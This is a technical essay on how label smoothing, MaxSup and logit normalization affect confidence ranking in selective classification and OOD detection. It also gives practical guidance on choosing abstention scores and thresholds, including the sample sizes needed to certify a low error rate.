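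Zhou and colleagues also measured the features of a ResNet-50. On validation images, variation within classes fell from 0.331 with cross-entropy to 0.254 with label smoothing, but only to 0.300 with MaxSup. To test whether the features transferred to another task, they trained a linear CIFAR-10 classifier on them. It reached 81.4% accuracy with features from the cross-entropy model, 74.6% with label smoothing and 81.0% with MaxSup. They regard this as an advantage of MaxSup over post-hoc logit normalization, which does not change a smoothed network's compressed features.

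Looser clusters may not help OOD detection, however. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan found that stronger neural collapse, the tendency of a network's features to contract around one point per class, improves OOD detection but makes the network generalize less well to other data. MaxSup's better transfer could therefore come with worse detection by some scores.

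One MaxSup test does carry the label "out-of-distribution". It uses CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, whose corrupted images still belong to the training classes, so it measures robustness and not OOD detection. MaxSup had an error rate of 36.2%, against 35.9% for smoothing and 35.4% for cross-entropy. Its calibration error was the lowest, at 0.145, against 0.158 and 0.260. (The text of the paper gives slightly different calibration errors from its table, though in the same order.)

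The main experiments on MaxSup measure only accuracy, calibration and features, not selective classification or OOD detection, so they don't show whether MaxSup avoids the damage that label smoothing does to the ranking.

### When the choice of penalty does not affect ranking

MaxSup and label smoothing would rank predictions identically in one theoretical case. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) analyse linear classifiers with two classes and a convex penalty on the logit, such as label smoothing. They prove that on Gaussian data all such penalties lead to weights that point in the same direction, Fisher's linear discriminant, which best separates the two class averages relative to the spread within each class. Changing the penalty or its strength changes only the length of the weight vector.

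Beck and colleagues draw conclusions about accuracy, but their result also has implications for ranking. In a two-class linear model, lengthening the weight vector multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the order of the confidences doesn't change. With two classes, MaxSup's penalty is α/2 times the absolute difference between the logits, so it belongs to the same family. If the classes are also equally common and have the same spread, ranking by distance from the boundary matches ranking by true probability, which is optimal under Chow's rule.

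In this simple setting, a penalty on the logits does not harm ranking, so there is no harm for MaxSup to correct. Deep networks differ from this setting in that they have many classes and fit some regions of the data badly. Any ranking advantage of MaxSup would have to come from those differences.

### Negative smoothing

If a positive α suppresses correct predictions too much, a negative α should have the opposite effect. Other researchers had proposed negative label smoothing in 2022, mainly for training on data with wrong labels. Xia and colleagues considered using it to undo the uneven suppression. With ten classes and α = −0.1, the target is 1.09 for the labelled class and −0.01 for every other class. In the wrong prediction from the table, the beagle's lead would shrink at a rate of 1.40, the same rate as with MaxSup.

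But no softmax output can match a target above 1 or below 0. If the labelled logit exceeds each of the other nine by g, the loss is

log(1 + 9e^(−g)) − 0.09g

The loss is about −0.9 at a logit gap of g = 10 and −9 at g = 100, and it falls without limit as g grows. One-hot cross-entropy also has no minimum at finite logits, but its gradient approaches zero as the gap widens. Here the gradient with respect to g approaches −0.09, so training keeps pushing the logits apart however confident the network is.

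Users of the original code had reported unstable training, and Xia and colleagues suspect this is the reason. They could not train stably enough to test selective classification, so it remains unknown whether negative smoothing would improve the ranking. MaxSup avoids the problem because its penalty still grows with confidence when the prediction is right.

### Training-time logit normalization

The third loss came from work on OOD detection. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) note that the direction of a logit vector determines the predicted class, while its length affects only the confidence, which cross-entropy keeps pushing up. When they trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, the logit vectors grew longer for both CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar images of house numbers.

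Their loss removes the length from training. Writing ‖z‖ for the Euclidean length of the logits, it is

loss = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_k exp(z_k / (τ‖z‖)) ]

The scaled logits always have length 1/τ, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing their direction. The constant τ has to be small because, with ten classes and τ = 1, the loss cannot fall below about 0.80, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which gives a length of 25 and allows logit gaps of up to about 26. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, widening the gap beyond 4.5 no longer reduces the loss.

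At test time, the method applies the ordinary softmax to the unnormalized logits. The length of the logit vector then helps distinguish CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Its average was 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for house numbers in the cross-entropy model, but 1.48 and 0.49 in the new one. Post-hoc logit normalization would remove this difference, so the two methods are not interchangeable despite their similar names.

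Wei and colleagues tested detection on six sets of unfamiliar images and averaged the results over five runs. The false positive rates are again for a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Training set | Score | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, normalized training | False positives, cross-entropy | False positives, normalized training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.916 | 0.969 | 49.5% | 15.7% |
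| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 0.931 | 0.961 | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.751 | 0.857 | 79.8% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 0.815 | 0.848 | 70.9% | 65.5% |

The two losses gave nearly the same accuracy, 94.7% for both on CIFAR-10 and 75.1% against 75.2% on CIFAR-100. Part of the gain in the softmax score was possible without retraining, since switching to the energy score cut the cross-entropy model's false positives on CIFAR-10 from 49.5% to 26.8%. The benefit varied between test sets. For the CIFAR-100 network, false positives on photographs of places fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%.

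Wei and colleagues tried adding a penalty proportional to the length of the logit vector, but it gave an AUROC of only 0.733 on CIFAR-10, far below plain cross-entropy. The average lengths shrank to 1.90 for familiar images and 1.74 for unfamiliar ones, which left little difference between the two groups. Normalized training also ended with small logits, but it kept the groups apart.

The calibration results suggest that the size of the confidence matters little for detection. The new CIFAR-10 network was the better detector, but its calibration error before any correction was 0.670, against 0.032 for cross-entropy, so a developer comparing those errors would have rejected it. It was right about 95% of the time with an average confidence near 28%. Temperature scaling reduced its error to 0.004, slightly better than the 0.007 that cross-entropy reached with the same correction.

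These 2022 results come from images 32 pixels wide, with at most 100 classes, so they don't show how the method performs on ImageNet or on hard test sets such as NINCO. The main experiments compare the method with cross-entropy, not label smoothing. They also don't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and many OOD detection methods make that separation worse.

### Accuracy and ranking together

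Of the three losses, only training-time logit normalization has direct evidence of improving a ranking while preserving accuracy, and that evidence is for OOD detection on small images. MaxSup has better accuracy results on ImageNet, but its effect on ranking is only predicted from the gradients. For selective classification, a developer who wants the accuracy gain from smoothing has stronger evidence for training with ordinary smoothing and applying logit normalization post hoc than for using MaxSup.

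The missing MaxSup test would simply add MaxSup to the ResNet-50 comparison by Xia and colleagues, with the same training recipe and values of α, and measure coverage at 1% risk. Recording which training images each network still misclassifies would also show how long the two losses differ.

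## Setting up abstention in deployed models

Most developers start with a pretrained classifier whose training loss someone else chose. Before they let it abstain, they need to check how well its confidence ranks its predictions, choose a score, set a threshold that works on new data, and plan what to do with rejected inputs. Cattelan and Silva suggest handling those inputs as if there were no model, for example by sending them to a specialist. The specialist's capacity then determines the minimum coverage. If a clinic's staff can review 3,000 of every 10,000 scans, the model has to answer at least 70%.

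### Checking the model

Developers should look for label smoothing, mixup and CutMix in the training code, because papers often omit these settings. In PyTorch, label smoothing is an option of the cross-entropy loss function, so it is easy to overlook. For a fine-tuned model, developers should check both pretraining and fine-tuning, since either stage may have used soft labels.

Label smoothing in the training recipe is a reason to suspect that abstention will work poorly, but not proof, because the harm depends on the rest of the training. The next step is to run the model on labelled examples from its intended use, then plot the risk-coverage curve and compute the calibration error. The low-coverage end of the curve matters most when the risk limit is strict. If risk stays flat or rises as coverage falls, the most confident predictions contain too many errors, even if the model is well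 calibrated.

Rounding can distort the low-coverage end of the risk-coverage curve. In single precision, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the other classes' combined probability falls below about 3 in 100 million, so a cross-entropy model's most confident predictions can tie. Xia and colleagues avoided most such errors by computing all their scores in double precision.

If the curve looks poor, comparing the max logits of correct and wrong predictions at equal softmax confidence can help explain why. Xia and colleagues did this with a sliding window 0.05 wide. The safest approach is to subtract each input's mean logit first, as logit normalization does. If wrong predictions have clearly higher max logits, normalization will probably help. A small sample can mislead, since 400 predictions with 97% accuracy include only 12 errors.

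### Choosing a confidence score

Logit normalization is easy to try whatever the max logits look like, and the developer can use the maximum softmax probability instead if normalization doesn't help.

Cattelan and Silva recommend choosing p by the measure that matters to the user. AURC averages over all coverages, including many that a strict system would never use. Coverage at the required risk is closer to the goal, but it is noisy in a small sample because it can depend on a handful of errors. A compromise is to average the risk only up to some maximum coverage, as *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) does when comparing scores. A developer choosing between classifiers should tune each one's score first, because tuning can change which is best.

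Temperature scaling for calibration is not a substitute, because it chooses the temperature T that best fits the probabilities to the labels overall. If a smoothed model's confidence is already about right on average, the best T will be close to 1, and scaling will change almost nothing, however badly the model ranks its predictions.

Other temperatures can change the ranking. As T approaches zero, for example, the ranking approaches the one given by the gap between the top two logits. Liang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the best possible classifier for four overlapping clouds of simulated points. Multiplying its logits by 0.1, 1, 2 or 4 changed no predicted class but gave different risk-coverage curves. A developer can therefore improve the ranking by tuning T for AURC, but tuning it for calibration improves the ranking only by chance.

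Users may still want a probability alongside the decision to answer or abstain. Developers can estimate one by grouping held-out predictions by normalized score and measuring each group's accuracy. The system can then show users the accuracy for the group that matches a new prediction's score, while still applying its threshold to the score.

### Rejecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier should reject familiar inputs it is likely to misclassify and inputs that belong to none of its classes. Liang and colleagues also consider shifted inputs, such as blurred photographs of known classes, which the model may or may not classify correctly. They argue that a system should reject any input it is likely to get wrong, whatever the reason.

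OOD detection alone doesn't separate a classifier's correct answers from its errors. If a classifier is right on 90% of familiar inputs, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still leave a 10% error rate on the familiar ones. A detector that rejects every blurred photograph would also discard many correct answers.

The score used for abstention also needs to flag unfamiliar inputs, not just errors on familiar ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs belong to no known class, and the system accepts 6,000 of the familiar inputs with 30 errors, a risk of 0.5%. If it also accepts 50 of the 500 unfamiliar inputs, all 50 are errors, and the risk rises to 1.3%. To keep the risk below 1%, it can accept at most 30 of the 500.

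Liang and colleagues compared scores on mixtures of these inputs. One of their models was EVA, an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy. They tested it on 50,000 ImageNet validation images, then added 17,256 photographs from classes outside ImageNet. The table gives the risk averaged over coverages up to 10% and over all coverages. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis proposed in 2022, combines softmax confidence with an OOD score.

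| Score | Familiar images, up to 10% | Familiar images, all coverages | With unfamiliar classes, up to 10% | With unfamiliar classes, all coverages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two logits | 0.16% | 2.39% | 1.04% | 11.7% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.20% | 3.38% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
| SIRC | 2.23% | 3.36% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Max logit | 5.53% | 4.57% | 21.1% | 14.9% |
| Energy | 8.13% | 6.90% | 27.3% | 18.1% |
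| Nearest neighbours | 0.99% | 4.58% | 1.18% | 10.8% |
| ViM | 5.48% | 8.31% | 5.83% | 13.4% |

On familiar images, every score designed for OOD detection had a higher average risk over all coverages than the maximum softmax probability, and the energy score had about twice its risk. With unfamiliar classes added, the nearest-neighbour score did best overall, and the gap between the top two logits did nearly as well. This gap was the only score near the top in all four columns, and it needs neither tuning nor training data.

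With EVA, the combined score, SIRC, was slightly better than softmax confidence on familiar images but worse once unfamiliar classes were present. This comparison may understate SIRC's performance, because Liang and colleagues set its parameters on a small sample of test images instead of the training data. They also gave the nearest-neighbour score an advantage by using the number of neighbours that had worked best.

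EVA's softmax scores rank its predictions poorly at low coverage, much like a smoothed model's. The large improvement from using the logit gap is also consistent with smoothing. But Liang and colleagues did not vary the training recipe, so we can't tell from their results whether smoothing was responsible.

No score was best on every task, and the better scores differed much less on two other tasks, where the shifted inputs all came from known classes. With animal photographs from both old and new locations, the average risk over all coverages was 9.9% for SIRC, 10.0% for the logit gap and 10.1% for softmax confidence, but 27.9% for the max logit. With Amazon reviews from both old and new users, it was 13.9% for SIRC, 14.2% for the logit gap and 14.0% for softmax confidence, and the max logit was only slightly worse at 14.4%.

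A simpler way to combine scores is to set two thresholds, one for likely errors and one for unfamiliar inputs, and have the model answer only if an input passes both. Each threshold rejects some inputs that the model would have classified correctly. For example, if a detector keeps 95% of familiar inputs and the error score keeps 60% of those, coverage of familiar inputs falls to 57%. The developer therefore has to measure risk and coverage with both thresholds applied.

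Another option is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. Xia and colleagues describe ensembles as reliable for detecting errors, unfamiliar inputs and both together. Cattelan and Silva point to evidence that ensembles may be more accurate without being better at estimating their own uncertainty. An ensemble also requires running several networks on every input.

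Liang and colleagues did not include logit normalization in this comparison, and Cattelan and Silva tested it only on images of known classes. A developer who expects unfamiliar inputs should therefore collect realistic examples of them and use these to compare the normalized score with the logit gap and a feature-based score.

### How many examples a strict threshold needs

Liang and colleagues measured the potential of each score directly on test data and left the choice of threshold to future work. In deployment, the threshold has to be fixed in advance, and the developer needs evidence that it will keep the risk low on new inputs. This requires three separate sets of labelled examples:

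1. A tuning set, for choosing the score and the value of p.
2. A threshold set, for finding a threshold that meets the target risk.
3. A test set, for checking that one threshold without further changes.

If a developer chooses and checks a threshold on the same examples, its error rate will look too low, because the choice favours thresholds that happened to let through few errors on those examples.

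Supporting an error rate below 1% among accepted predictions at 95% confidence requires at least 299 independent accepted examples with no errors. If the true rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no errors in 299 such examples would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. For another limit r, the number required is about 3/r (59 examples for 5% and 2,995 for 0.1%).

These are accepted examples, so the labelled set must be larger. At 10% coverage, for instance, getting 299 accepted examples takes about 3,000 labelled ones.

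Even a good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 examples without a mistake. A larger test can allow a few errors and still support the same claim, provided the developer fixes its size in advance:

| Errors allowed | Accepted examples needed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
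| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

Trying several thresholds on the test set weakens the evidence, because each extra threshold increases the chance that one passes by luck. To test ten thresholds and keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5%, a developer could require 99.5% confidence for each. That raises the number of error-free examples needed from 299 to 528.

A model with near-zero coverage can't pass. For example, the ResNet-50 that Xia and colleagues trained with label smoothing at α = 0.1 accepted only 0.05% of images at 1% risk, which is two or three from a test set of 5,000. Even three correct answers would rule out only error rates above 63%. Collecting 299 accepted images would take about 600,000 labelled ones. Lowering the threshold would not help, since the measured risk was above 1% at every higher coverage.

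The cross-entropy version accepted 15.66% of images at 1% risk, so about 1,900 labelled images would yield 299 accepted ones. But a model whose true risk is exactly 1% passes the test only 5% of the time. The developer would need a stricter threshold, with a risk well below 1%, which would lower coverage.

The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent and resemble future inputs. A model often makes the same mistake on neighbouring pixels in a street scene or successive frames of a video, so 299 such pixels or frames provide much less evidence than 299 separate scenes.

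### Testing on shifted data

A threshold that works on clean data may fail when conditions change. In Cattelan and Silva's tests, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% on clean ImageNet images to 67.8% at the mildest level of corruption and 26.5% at the most severe. A developer should keep the threshold fixed and measure risk and coverage under each condition the system is likely to encounter, such as a new camera or poor light.

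If the ranking stays reliable, a drop in accuracy should mostly appear as lower coverage, because the model becomes less confident and abstains more often. A rise in risk is more dangerous, since users see the same number of answers but more of them are wrong. The mixture of photographs and sketches that Xia and colleagues used is a good template for this test, because it shows which kind of input the accepted errors come from.

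Conditions can also change after deployment. Coverage is easy to monitor because it requires no labels, and a sudden shift suggests the inputs have changed. But coverage can stay constant while risk rises, so someone also needs to label a random sample of accepted predictions from time to time. The same table shows how large each sample must be.

### When a smoothed model is still a good choice

If a system answers every input and nobody uses its confidence scores, smoothing's effect on their ranking does no harm. The accuracy gain is then a good reason to choose a smoothed model.

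Some systems that aren't described as abstaining also rank predictions by confidence. In a model cascade, for example, a small network answers easy inputs and passes uncertain ones to a larger network. A review queue that shows people the least confident predictions first also depends on the ranking. Label smoothing could harm both in the same way it harms a selective classifier.

A smoothed model can also be a good choice for a system that rejects only a few inputs, because its higher accuracy can then outweigh its worse confidence ranking. The coverage below which it loses this advantage varies by model, so a developer with both smoothed and unsmoothed versions should compare them at the intended coverage. High coverage is a weaker reason to choose the smoothed model if unfamiliar inputs are common, since smoothing can make these harder to detect.

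### Smoothing in language models

Language models can also abstain based on their confidence, and some researchers have proposed label smoothing to make that confidence more accurate. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025) found that instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of instructions and good responses, made models overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

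The model predicts a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each prediction is a classification over its whole vocabulary. Lu and colleagues smoothed these labels with α = 0.1. They tuned three models on three instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and on two other multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the MMLU results after tuning on the Tulu3 dataset:

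| Model | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothing | Calibration error, no smoothing | Calibration error, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Calibration error fell in every combination of model, dataset and benchmark that Lu and colleagues report, while accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. The benefit was smaller for LLaMA3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability on one token as strongly, which leaves less overconfidence to correct.

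Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this pattern. It is small and has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, yet its calibration error fell the most. The paper's explanation is that the model caps its logits, which allows small models to become overconfident. But by the paper's own formula, smaller logits should make it harder for a model to concentrate its probability, so this explanation is unconvincing.

Lu and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, but not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so their results don't show whether smoothing makes a language model better or worse at abstaining. In image classifiers, calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. A small text classifier also ranked its predictions worse with smoothing in the film-review test by Xia and colleagues.

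Neither result necessarily carries over to instruction tuning. With 256,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest at a logit gap of about 14.7, compared with 9.1 for 1,000 classes. If confidence on a four-option question depends only on the logits of the four answer letters, a gap of 14.7 still allows a confidence above 0.99999. The smoothed target would then put almost no direct limit on confidence, so it would have to improve calibration indirectly, and its effect on ranking is hard to predict.

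Measuring that effect would need no further training. The answers and confidences used to calculate the calibration error are also enough to compute the AUROC and plot a risk-coverage curve for each model, with and without smoothing.
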